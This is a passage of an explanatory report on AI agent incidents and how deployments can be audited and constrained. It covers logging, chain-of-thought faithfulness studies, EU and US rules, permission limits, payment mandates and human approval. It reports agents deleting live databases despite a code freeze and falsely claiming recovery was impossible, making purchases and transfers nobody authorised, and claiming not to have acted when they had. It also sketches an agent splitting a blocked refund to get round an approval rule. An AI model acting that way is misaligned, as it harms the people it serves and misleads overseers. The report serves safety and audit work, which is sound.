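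The next month, the Swedish version of the television competition *The Challenge* lost its finished edit a few weeks before release. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Reports do not describe the agent's job on the server.

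These explanations are compatible if a person mistakenly gave an agent permission to delete the files, but TV4's denial leaves the agent's role in doubt, so nobody can say whether testing it would have helped. The programme director said that the backup system had failed, so the editors had to cut the season again from the raw footage, which survived. Trying to restore the edit from the backup beforehand would have exposed the backup fault, whoever deleted the files.

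### Bad choices or bad access control?

The model's choice was only part of what went wrong in each case.

| Case | What the agent did | What allowed it | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Bought eggs when asked to find them | A logged-in browser with a saved card | No refund reported |
| Replit | Deleted data during a freeze | One database for development and live use | Full recovery, after a false claim that it was impossible |
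| PocketOS | Deleted a volume to fix a credential problem | A token with power over the whole account | The host recovered the data about three days later |
| Television edit | Disputed | Reported access to the production server | Failed backup, but the raw footage survived |

Some engineers see the deletions as ordinary failures of access management, in which an organisation gives a person or program more access than the job requires. The flyingpenguin security blog post *Help! Nobody (Cursor Running Opus Agent) Just Burned PocketOS to the Ground* calls the stored key at PocketOS "the oldest authorization failure known". Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, classifies such deletions as "tool failures" rather than agent failures. Madden was writing for Prisma, which sells database tools and so has an interest in that diagnosis, but good evidence supports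 it.

On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same API command. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said. Customers had 48 hours to cancel a deletion only if they had made it through Railway's dashboard. Railway therefore knew that a single API request from a person, a script or an agent could destroy a customer's data at once. It extended the 48-hour delay to the API only after the PocketOS incident.

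Crane largely agrees with this reading. Crane blames Cursor and Railway for relying on instructions that a model may not follow, and asks for tokens with limited permissions and backups stored elsewhere.

But bad access control only explains why the deletion request succeeded, not why the agent sent it. An ordinary script with the same token would have sent only the requests its programmer had written, and nobody at PocketOS had written one to delete the live volume. A forgotten token is always a danger if a thief finds it, but an agent may also find it while searching unrelated files for another way to finish a blocked task, which conventional programs don't do. The "persistence" in Anthropic's October 2026 report is another example of this behaviour. Permissions that caused no harm for years can therefore become dangerous when a company switches from scripts to agents.

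Poor access management explains the egg purchase less well. A grocery site normally uses the same login for checking prices and placing orders, so the access Operator needed for its task also let it buy, although Fowler could have removed the saved cards first. The main failure was that Operator bought the eggs without asking. At Replit, the shared database was bad design, but the agent also failed to follow Lemkin's clear instruction.

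In the two database cases, it seems that either a different choice by the agent or tighter permissions would have prevented the loss of live data, so it is hard to say that one was the real cause. But a company can check permissions more fully in advance than it can check an agent's choices. Tests could at best have shown how often the agent would ignore a freeze or look for another token, while the token's scope was fixed and PocketOS could have looked it up.

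### Payments and disclosures

The egg purchase is probably the best-documented case of a deployed agent spending money without approval. The sum was small and went to a legitimate shop. It is hard to find an equally well-documented case of an agent sending a large sum to the wrong recipient, though one may have happened.

Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the security company Cyera, describe a case in which a user told Claude Code to close one trading position. Claude Code moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency designed to be worth one dollar per unit, from one of the user's wallets to another. This was nearly all the USDT the user had available. The account comes from the user's bug report. Most of the other financial losses Halamish and Tokarev describe are runaway computing bills or bad trades.

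A company that absorbs the loss from a mistaken payment has little reason to publicise it, so the shortage of public cases is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Developers have also kept some agents away from large payments. For example, OpenAI meant Operator to refuse banking transactions, and it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in a synthetic test.

Clear examples of agents sending data by mistake are also scarce. Halamish and Tokarev count 22 incidents of exposed data or secrets. In one, Claude Code displayed secret keys in its output on a developer's machine, but an outsider may not have seen them. In another, a Sears customer-service system exposed 3.7 million records through a publicly accessible database or interface. That leak was serious, but no agent chose to send the records to anyone. The false police tip in Anthropic's October 2026 report is a clearer example of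 an agent sending something it should not have, though that agent was not serving customers.

### Incidents without a denominator

Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 public records from incident databases, news reports, research and online discussions, covering September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

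The collection is strong evidence that harmful deletions are not confined to one product, because its 65 incidents of deletion or destroyed code involve agents from several companies. The exact totals are less reliable. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, matching neither 188 nor 344. Some incidents may belong to more than one category, but the article contains no explanation of the difference. It also lists three separate incidents that each ended in a bill of exactly $47,000, so one story may have been counted more than once. Cyera sells data-security products, so it benefits if customers think the problem is large.

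Even a complete list of incidents would not give a failure rate, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. The 188 cases would mean a rate of one in a thousand if they came from 188,000 runs, but one in a million if they came from 188 million. The number of incidents is also uncertain, since Halamish and Tokarev believe that companies do not disclose many of them.

A rise in reported incidents does not necessarily mean that agents have become riskier. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. If companies ran ten times as many agents and reported ten times as many incidents, each run would be as risky as before. Greater press interest could also increase the number of reports without any change in the agents.

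OpenAI's Operator trial was much smaller, but it included the total number of prompts as well as the number of mistakes. If its 100 prompts were a random sample of real requests, five serious mistakes would imply, with 95% confidence, a rate between about 1.6% and 11.3% for the model without safeguards. That range is wide and applies only to an early model, but Cyera's 188 cases can't be used to estimate a rate at all. Collections of incidents are more useful for designing tests, because they can suggest situations that testers might otherwise leave out, such as a mismatched credential during a routine task.

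Surveys do give incident rates, but usually as a share of organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the vendor Token Security, in which two-thirds of organisations had suffered an agent-related security incident in the past year. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the vendor Zenity, the figure was 47%, and 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their permissions.

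Neither survey measures how risky a single run is. A company that makes a million runs a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing an incident, has a 63% chance of at least one. A company that makes 1,000 runs a year has the same chance if each run has about a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident. The two companies are equally likely to report an incident, although the second company's agent is a thousand times as likely to cause one on any given run.

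## Can an agent's actions be reconstructed and explained afterwards?

Suppose the shop's agent pays a $400 refund on order A173, which cost $40, and an accountant notices a week later. The shop requires an employee's approval for any refund above $100. An auditor will want to know what the agent did, whether the shop can reproduce the run, and why the agent paid $400. A good log shows what the agent did. The shop can reproduce the run only if it can recreate the original conditions. Neither the log nor a successful rerun establishes why the model chose that amount, and the reasons the model writes down may not be the ones that led to the choice.

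### What the record has to contain

Huo and colleagues recommend using the trajectory to investigate failures because any agent can produce a trajectory, even an agent built on a rented model. But a trajectory alone does not include the agent's permissions, an employee's approval or the final state of the database. The table adds these to the items Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging.

| What the shop records | Example for order A173 | What an auditor can check |
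|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The provider's exact version name and a temperature of 1 | Which system acted |
| Full context | The message, date, refund policy, stored notes and list of tools | What information the model had |
| Raw output and parsed action | The model's text and the tool call that the shop's code extracted from it | Whether the model or the parser introduced the error |
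| Tool results | A price of $40 from the database | Whether the agent received wrong data |
| Random state, where available | The state of the random-number generator before each model call | Whether a rerun used the same random numbers |
| Permissions | A refund token with no upper limit | What the agent was able to do |
| Approvals and blocked attempts | The employee's name, the time and the amount on the screen | Whether the agent followed the shop's rules |
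| Final state of outside systems | One payment of $400 | What actually happened |

The last row matters because a trajectory contains only what the tools returned. If the connection dropped after the payment, the trajectory shows a timeout even though $400 left the shop's account.

A log can mention every action and still be useless for a particular question. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, consider rules that a computer can check, such as the shop's approval rule. Checking a rule $\pi$ against a log $L$ has three possible results:

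$$\pi(L) \in \{\text{comply},\ \text{violate},\ \text{undecidable}\}$$

They prove that if the log omits a required field at every relevant step, the result is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. If the shop's software never records approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether anyone approved the $400 refund. Even if it does record them, a missing entry could mean either that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to save the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase of a run to distinguish these two cases, but they regard the problem as open.

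The log should also include failed attempts. Suppose the agent had requested a $400 refund, the shop's software had blocked it, and the agent had then made four refunds of $100. A log of completed payments would show only four refunds that needed no approval. Only the blocked request would show that the agent got round the approval rule. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats a sequence of actions, rather than a single action, as the unit of harm.

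The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry $e_i$ gets a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone changes "$400" to "$40" in one entry, the fingerprints of that entry and all later ones no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. Nian and colleagues therefore rank digitally signed logs above hash chains, because an outsider can verify the signatures without relying on the original system. If the shop holds the signing key, it could still rewrite the log and sign it again, so somebody outside the shop should also keep a copy of the fingerprints. None of these methods can reveal an event that the software never recorded.

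Nian and colleagues say that most deployed systems could not support an audit of this kind, though their evidence is indirect. They cite a scan of six open-source agent projects that reported 617 security weaknesses, 64% of which involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Such weaknesses make records less trustworthy, but the scan did not measure how complete the projects' logs were.

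With a complete log, the auditor can find the $400 payment by a simple search, but finding the step where $40 became $400 may take much longer. Huo and colleagues note that the trajectory of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of failures by groups of agents, on which the best of three early automated methods identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) link each of an agent's conclusions to the actions, files and checks that support it, so that a reviewer can follow those links instead of reading everything. They demonstrate this on examples from data analysis and coding.

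### Running the agent again

Anyone with the log can read the recorded steps in order. The shop can also rerun the model and compare the new output with the log. An exact match requires the same model, context, settings and random numbers, the same order of arithmetic on the server, and recorded tool results in place of live ones.

Saving the random seed may not be enough. The random number generator moves to a new state each time the software draws a number, so a seed from when the server started helps little unless the auditor also knows how many numbers the software had drawn before the message about A173 arrived. Hydari and Iqbal point out that repeating a sampled output requires restoring the generator's state as well as reusing the prompt.

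If the rerun matches, the shop has good evidence that its log is accurate and includes everything needed to produce the $400 payment. If it doesn't, the log may be wrong, or some condition may have differed between the two runs.

The shop also can't learn how likely the error was from an exact rerun, because it produces the same $400 every time. To estimate this, the shop can restore the context and tool results but use new random numbers for each run. If the agent pays $400 in six of 200 runs, the probability of the error in that situation was roughly 1% to 6%. If it pays $400 in 190 of them, something in the context is probably causing the error, and other customers may have received wrong refunds for the same reason. This test requires the same model, but not deterministic servers.

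That can be a problem if the shop rents its model. It can log the version name, but it can't inspect the model's weights or control the servers, so even the same seed may not produce the same result. The provider may also have withdrawn the version by the time of the audit, as happened during Kozachek and Srivastava's experiments. Some providers also don't return the model's full reasoning text, so the shop can't log it.

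### Does the written reasoning explain the choice?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. An auditor might take this text as the explanation for an agent's action. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it names the factors that actually influenced the output.

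To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers commonly plant a hint. The model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment of this kind by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

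Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the experiment to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about 29% of those with hints. The worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases and the best in 89.9%. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the average was 53.9%. An agent that grants refunds because customers sound confident might therefore often fail to mention their confidence in its reasoning.

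These percentages are approximate. Three methods of deciding whether a model had acknowledged a hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. Each combination of model, question and hint also ran only once, on a rented service. Some answers may therefore have changed because of ordinary variation between runs rather than the hint, and the model would have been right not to mention the hint in those cases. But this probably can't explain the large differences between models.

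A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. The search was crude, since a text can mention a hint without stating that the model relied on it. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though answers may also omit the hint because they are shorter. Either way, the shop will learn more from the reasoning text, where it can get it, than from the reply to the customer.

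A model may also disclose some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues also found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Reasoning text may therefore be least informative about shortcuts that training has rewarded.

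*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research indicating that reasoning text is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. A model can't easily solve a long calculation without writing down the steps, so the steps have to affect the result. But the paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Deciding whether to grant a refund takes little calculation, so the reasoning text behind that decision may be less reliable.

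Measurements inside the model could eventually help. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin tested whether probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could predict when a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as a second language model that read the full reasoning, and probes applied afterwards did better. But a shop that rents its model cannot use probes, because it has no access to the internal activity.

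All the hint experiments used questions or puzzles instead of agents with tools, and newer models may behave differently. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sums up earlier studies as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. The text can still help an auditor decide what to check. If the agent wrote "the customer is owed $400 for ten items", the auditor has good reason to check how many items the customer ordered. But the auditor can't conclude that the customer's threatening tone had no effect just because the text doesn't mention it.

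### Explanations requested after an incident

After an incident, people often ask the agent why it acted as it did. PocketOS's founder asked and got what looked like a confession. The model writes such replies afterwards, from the conversation so far and the new question, as it does all its text. A question such as "Why did you ignore the rules?" already suggests part of the answer.

Sometimes the true cause of an action isn't in the text. The agent in the earlier example denied a refund without checking the order because of an unlikely random draw, and the model never receives the drawn number as text. If the shop asked for a reason, the model would probably generate a more sensible-sounding one, such as suspicious wording in the customer's message.

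An agent usually has no record of the run beyond what its software saved, whereas a human witness may remember facts that nobody wrote down. If the shop asks for an explanation in a new conversation, the agent may not have even the saved record. If the provider has updated the model since the run, a different model writes the explanation. The shop should therefore treat the explanation as a suggestion to check against the log. For example, if the agent writes that it misread the price, the auditor can look up the price that the database returned.

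A controlled comparison gives better evidence about the cause. Suppose the customer's message about A173 mentioned that similar vases sell for $400. The shop could rerun the agent 200 times with that sentence and 200 times without it. If the agent pays $400 in 60 of the runs with the sentence and two of the runs without it, the sentence almost certainly made the error more likely. This applies the method of the hint experiments to a single incident. The comparison can't show how the model processed the sentence, and the auditor has to guess which sentences to test, but it doesn't depend on the model's own explanation.

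### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, gives as one reason for regulation that people often cannot find out why an AI system took an action. The law's logging rules deal mainly with what a system did, and they cover only uses classed as high-risk. The Commission's examples of these uses include credit scoring but not refunds, so the shop's agent is probably outside the rules unless it also decides which customers may buy on credit.

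The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the times of each use and the people who checked the results. It doesn't require other systems to log the full context, the random state or the approvals.

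The company that supplies a high-risk system must keep the system's logs for at least six months and its technical documentation for ten years, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Record keeping* gives the same six-month minimum for organisations that use such a system. A customer who complains after seven months might therefore find that the logs no longer exist. Other laws can change the period, especially data protection law, because a log of full contexts contains a lot of personal information.

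The supplier's duty covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", which may exclude records a model provider keeps on its own servers. Another article partly fills this gap by requiring a written agreement with the provider on the information and technical access the supplier needs to comply. The supplier could use that agreement to ask for exact version names and for notice before the provider withdraws a model.

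None of these logging duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act and has been in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared.

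US banks have less specific guidance for agents. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced guidance from 2011 on how banks should control the risks of their models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank regulator, issued the same text as *Model Risk Management* (2026). But the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*.

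Banks still need controls when they use agents. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell explains that the regulators' general expectations about risk management continue to apply. The guidance is not strictly binding, even for the models it covers. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that regulators will criticise a bank only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or violations of law, not merely for departing from the guidance. In April, the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI.

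FINRA, the industry regulator for US brokers, published an annual oversight report in December 2025 with separate sections on generative AI and on books and records (FINRA, 2025). According to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the FINRA report discusses the risks of AI agents for the first time and reminds firms that their existing obligations still apply when they use generative AI. A broker whose AI agent writes to customers should therefore assume that it must keep those messages as it would keep an employee's.

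### Are agents easier to audit than people?

In some respects, an agent's actions are easier to reconstruct than an employee's. An employee who issues a refund may have taken a phone call, glanced at another screen or asked a colleague, and none of this appears in the order system. An agent can act only through software, which can record every step. Recording also adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that a program which checked each tool call and wrote a signed, hash-chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

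The shop can also experiment on an agent by restoring the same context 200 times and changing one sentence. This wouldn't work with an employee, who would remember the earlier attempts. People's explanations of their own decisions can be wrong too, so unfaithful reasoning doesn't by itself make agents harder to audit than people. Agents are probably easier to audit when their actions pass through well-logged software and the shop can still run the model.

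The claim is weaker when the auditor wants to know who was responsible. The customer may have supplied a false price, an employee may have written an ambiguous policy, and one agent may have passed the task to another. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their recording program identifies whatever made the final call more reliably than the chain of people and programs behind it. Unlike an agent, an employee can describe an unrecorded instruction from a manager and face consequences for lying about it.

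The amount of data also makes errors hard to find. If each of the shop's 10,000 daily runs produces 5,000 tokens, the logs grow by 50 million tokens a day. Employees can read only a small sample, so an error with no obvious sign, such as a refund for a parcel that arrived intact, may go unnoticed even in a perfect log.

The advantage also depends on what the shop decides before anything goes wrong, since nobody can add a missing field to a log afterwards. If an agent shares a login with employees, the log may show that someone deleted a file but not whether it was the agent. In the dispute over the deleted Swedish television edit, a log from a server where the agent had its own account could have settled that question.

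## Which safeguards hold when the agent's behaviour cannot be guaranteed?

A log can show that the shop's agent paid $400 for a $40 vase, but only after the money has gone. To prevent the payment, the shop can make the agent less likely to attempt it through better instructions, training and testing. Or it can use enforced limits to block the attempt, which would still work if the next version of the model were worse.

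Restricting an agent's access is a more reliable safeguard than giving it instructions, because the agent can ignore an instruction. Lemkin typed the code freeze into his conversation with Replit's agent, which could ignore it. If the agent had lacked permission to change the live database, it could not have deleted the records. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends blocking an agent's access to a tool over telling the agent not to use it.

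### One refund, six limits

A customer writes that order A173 arrived damaged, and the agent requests a refund. The table shows six limits that ordinary software could apply.

| Limit | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions: the agent can only look up orders and request refunds | The agent can't delete the database | Misuse of the two permitted tools |
| A cap: refunds on an order never exceed its price | The shop pays out at most $40 on this order | Whether the customer deserves the $40, and who receives it |
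| A check before execution: code compares the request with the order record | No refund breaks a written rule, such as the 30-day limit | False claims that satisfy every rule |
| A delay: the money leaves after 24 hours | Time to cancel | Whether anyone notices the mistake |
| Duplicate protection: one reference per complaint | At most one payment per reference | Two references for the same complaint |
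| A compensating action: the shop asks for the money back | A planned response to a known error | Whether the customer returns the money |

These guarantees hold only if the code is correct and the agent cannot bypass it, for example through a browser logged in to the shop's bank.

Permissions are often wider than the job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber-security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file. Someone asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend credentials that cover only the current task and expire when it ends. A token that worked only for order A173, and only for ten minutes, would also stop the agent from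 refunding order A137 by mistake.

The cap limits the amount but not the choice of payee. If the agent confuses A173 with A137 and both orders cost $40, the wrong customer gets $40. The shop can have its payment software return money only to the card that paid for the order, which prevents refunds to strangers but not to the wrong customer. Similarly, if the shop restricts supplier payments to an approved list, the agent can still pay the wrong supplier on that list.

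A cap on each order also does little to limit the total. With 10,000 requests a day, the agent could still pay out $400,000. If genuine refunds usually come to about $60,000, the shop might add a daily cap of $80,000 and accept that some customers will have to wait for their refunds after an unusually bad day. All copies of the agent would have to share one running total to avoid the combined overspending in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation.

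How much a delay helps depends on what the shop does with the time. Employees can't inspect thousands of pending refunds, but software could compare them with the courier's damage reports overnight, or alert someone if the total is three times the usual amount.

Duplicate protection depends on how the shop's software creates the reference. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model retrying a request may word it differently. If the software calculates the reference from that text, "vase broken" and "item damaged in transit" will produce two references and two refunds. A reference based on the order number avoids this, but it would block a valid refund for another item in the same order. The shop could use the order and item numbers together.

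### Valid commands and wrong commands

In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested how much a check before execution can catch, using 9,930 commands for 482 command-line programs. A fifth of the commands were valid examples from a human-written collection. Althoubi made the rest by breaking valid commands in one of four ways: naming a program that doesn't exist, garbling the syntax, adding an invalid long option, or adding an invalid short option.

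The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10% of the valid ones. The tests of syntax and program names caught every error of those two kinds, which made up half of all errors, and rejected no valid commands. All 198 false alarms came from the test of options, which relies on each program's help text and failed to find some real options there. Skipping one ambiguous type of option cut the false alarm rate to 7% without missing any more errors. Althoubi suggests letting the syntax and program-name tests block a command, while the test of options only issues a warning.

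Four-fifths of the commands in this experiment were invalid, surely a much higher share than a working agent produces. If 1% of an agent's commands were invalid, then out of every 10,000 commands the original checker would correctly reject about 96 and wrongly reject 990. Many invalid commands would have failed harmlessly with an error message anyway.

A valid command can still be the wrong one. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was valid, and Railway's system carried it out as designed. Althoubi states that the checker does not judge whether the intended change is correct.

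Althoubi's tests of code edits suggest a better use for such checks. Some agents specify an edit by line number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". If someone has since added a line above those lines, the edit overwrites the wrong text and still reports success. In the tests, a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of files. When the edit had to quote the exact text it was replacing, and the software refused unclear matches, no edit silently went to the wrong place. Some edits failed, but the agent could read the error and try again.

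The shop could design its refund tool in the same way. The tool would require the order number, item and price, and refuse the request unless all three matched the database. An agent that wrote A137 when it meant A173 would get an error, unless the two orders were for the same vase.

### Actions that take several steps

A complaint may require more than one action. The agent might cancel the original order, reserve a replacement vase and book a courier. If no courier is available, the customer could end up with neither the original order nor a replacement.

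One remedy is a staged commit. The tools add each proposed action to a list without carrying it out, and the changes take effect only after ordinary code has checked the whole list. This can catch combinations of actions that look harmless separately, such as a full refund and a free replacement for the same vase. But like shadow running, it works badly when a later step depends on the real result of an earlier one.

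Garcia-Molina and Salem described another remedy in *Sagas* (1987), a paper about databases. A database often locks the records that a transaction is using, so a transaction that lasts for hours can hold up everyone else. Garcia-Molina and Salem split a long job into short transactions $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which becomes permanent as soon as it finishes. The programmer pairs each one that might need undoing with a compensating transaction, $C_i$, that offsets its effects. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

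$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j,\; C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Either the whole job finishes, or the system compensates for every completed step in reverse order. If the courier booking fails, the shop's software releases the reserved vase and then reinstates the original order.

Compensation doesn't return the world to its earlier state. While the agent held the replacement vase, another customer may have seen that it was out of stock and shopped elsewhere. The guarantee also assumes that each compensating transaction eventually succeeds. That is realistic for a reservation in the shop's own database, but not for an email. The shop should therefore delay any step it can't compensate for until every other step that might fail has succeeded.

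Nobody writes down an agent's sequence of steps in advance, so the shop would have to define a compensating action for each tool, and its software would have to record each step as the agent completes it. Wang and colleagues write that agent software often keeps no such record. Restoring an agent from a saved copy does not reverse its payments at the bank, and without such a record the restored agent may make the same payment again.

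A language model analysed 95 failed runs of systems built from several agents to find out how often restoring the agent would help. Returning the agent to the point just before the first error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. Most of the runs were attempts to answer questions, so the proportions may be different for agents that handle money. But compensation only helps once somebody or something has detected the error.

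Reversing an agent's action may require another organisation's cooperation. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to do what its user asked. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that an organisation has fewer controls when its agents deal with agents that other organisations run.

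### Signed payment mandates

When a customer's agent buys something, the seller needs evidence that the customer agreed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed records of authorisation. A checkout mandate goes to the seller and covers the items, while a payment mandate authorises the payment. Either mandate can be open, setting out the customer's constraints, or closed, referring to one specific purchase.

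A user might sign an open mandate for a dozen eggs at no more than $15 including delivery. Once the agent has chosen a shop, a closed mandate records the exact basket and total. Under the AP2 specification, the seller checks that the agent may buy those items, and the seller's payment processor checks that the payment credential covers that checkout. The user gives informed consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that the parties rely on for this purpose. The related Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) requires the checkout mandate to include the seller's own signed authorisation, so any later change to the price should invalidate a signature.

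Operator could not have bought Fowler's eggs under these rules, because Fowler had only asked it to find a price and had signed nothing. But the rules cover only payments that use the protocol, so an agent with a browser and a saved card could still order the eggs through a website's normal checkout.

Mandates are better at proving consent than at ensuring good choices. With an open mandate for eggs under $15, the agent could buy overpriced eggs for $14.99. The agent can also authorise a closed mandate in place of the user, so the user may never see the final basket. A signature does not make the payment reversible, but a clear record of what the user authorised should make disputes easier to settle.

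IMDA describes a comparable system at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks any action outside these terms. It also stores the salaries and bank details, which the agent never receives and so cannot leak. The agent could presumably still accept an expense claim that it should have questioned, as long as the total stayed under the cap.

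### When a person has to approve

Some refund claims need an employee's judgment because fixed rules can't decide, for example, whether the vase in a customer's photograph is broken or whether it is the one the customer bought. Software can guarantee that no refund above $100 goes out until an employee approves it, but it can't guarantee that the employee checks the photograph carefully.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests stop paying close attention. The 93% figure alone is weak evidence of such fatigue, because a careful reviewer would also accept 93% of requests if 93% were harmless.

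*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom had set their coding agent to run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Because a Python program can delete files or send data, this setting removes much of the protection that human approval provides. Neither company reports how often tired users approve a harmful request. Both offer automated reviewers as the solution, so they have an interest in describing human approval as ineffective.

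Experienced users approve fewer actions individually. In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

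That is a sensible way to supervise file edits, which a programmer can reverse. It is much less useful for making an instant payment or deleting a database. PocketOS, for example, lost its live data in nine seconds. Such actions need approval before the agent carries them out.

The shop can keep approval meaningful by asking for it rarely. If an employee needs 30 seconds per request, checking all 10,000 would take 83 hours a day. Checking only those over $100 would take less than two hours if there were 200 a day. IMDA advises keeping each request for approval short and clear about the risk, and monitoring how often employees overrule the agent and how quickly they respond. If employees refuse very few requests, they may be approving everything without checking, or the agent may rarely make mistakes. The shop could find out which by adding to the queue a few refunds that should be refused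 and counting how many the employees approve.

### The agent's own caution

An agent can also stop by itself when something looks wrong. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems. The agent should act in one task of each pair, but a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask a question, for example because two records contradict each other or a tool is missing. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

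The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of the tasks where they should hold back.

The models were also no more cautious when an action would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of those that only asked for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. Three models attempted a $5 million transfer, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low and so accidentally acted as a spending cap.

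In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user it had not. An employee who relied on the agent's message would have no reason to look for the payment.

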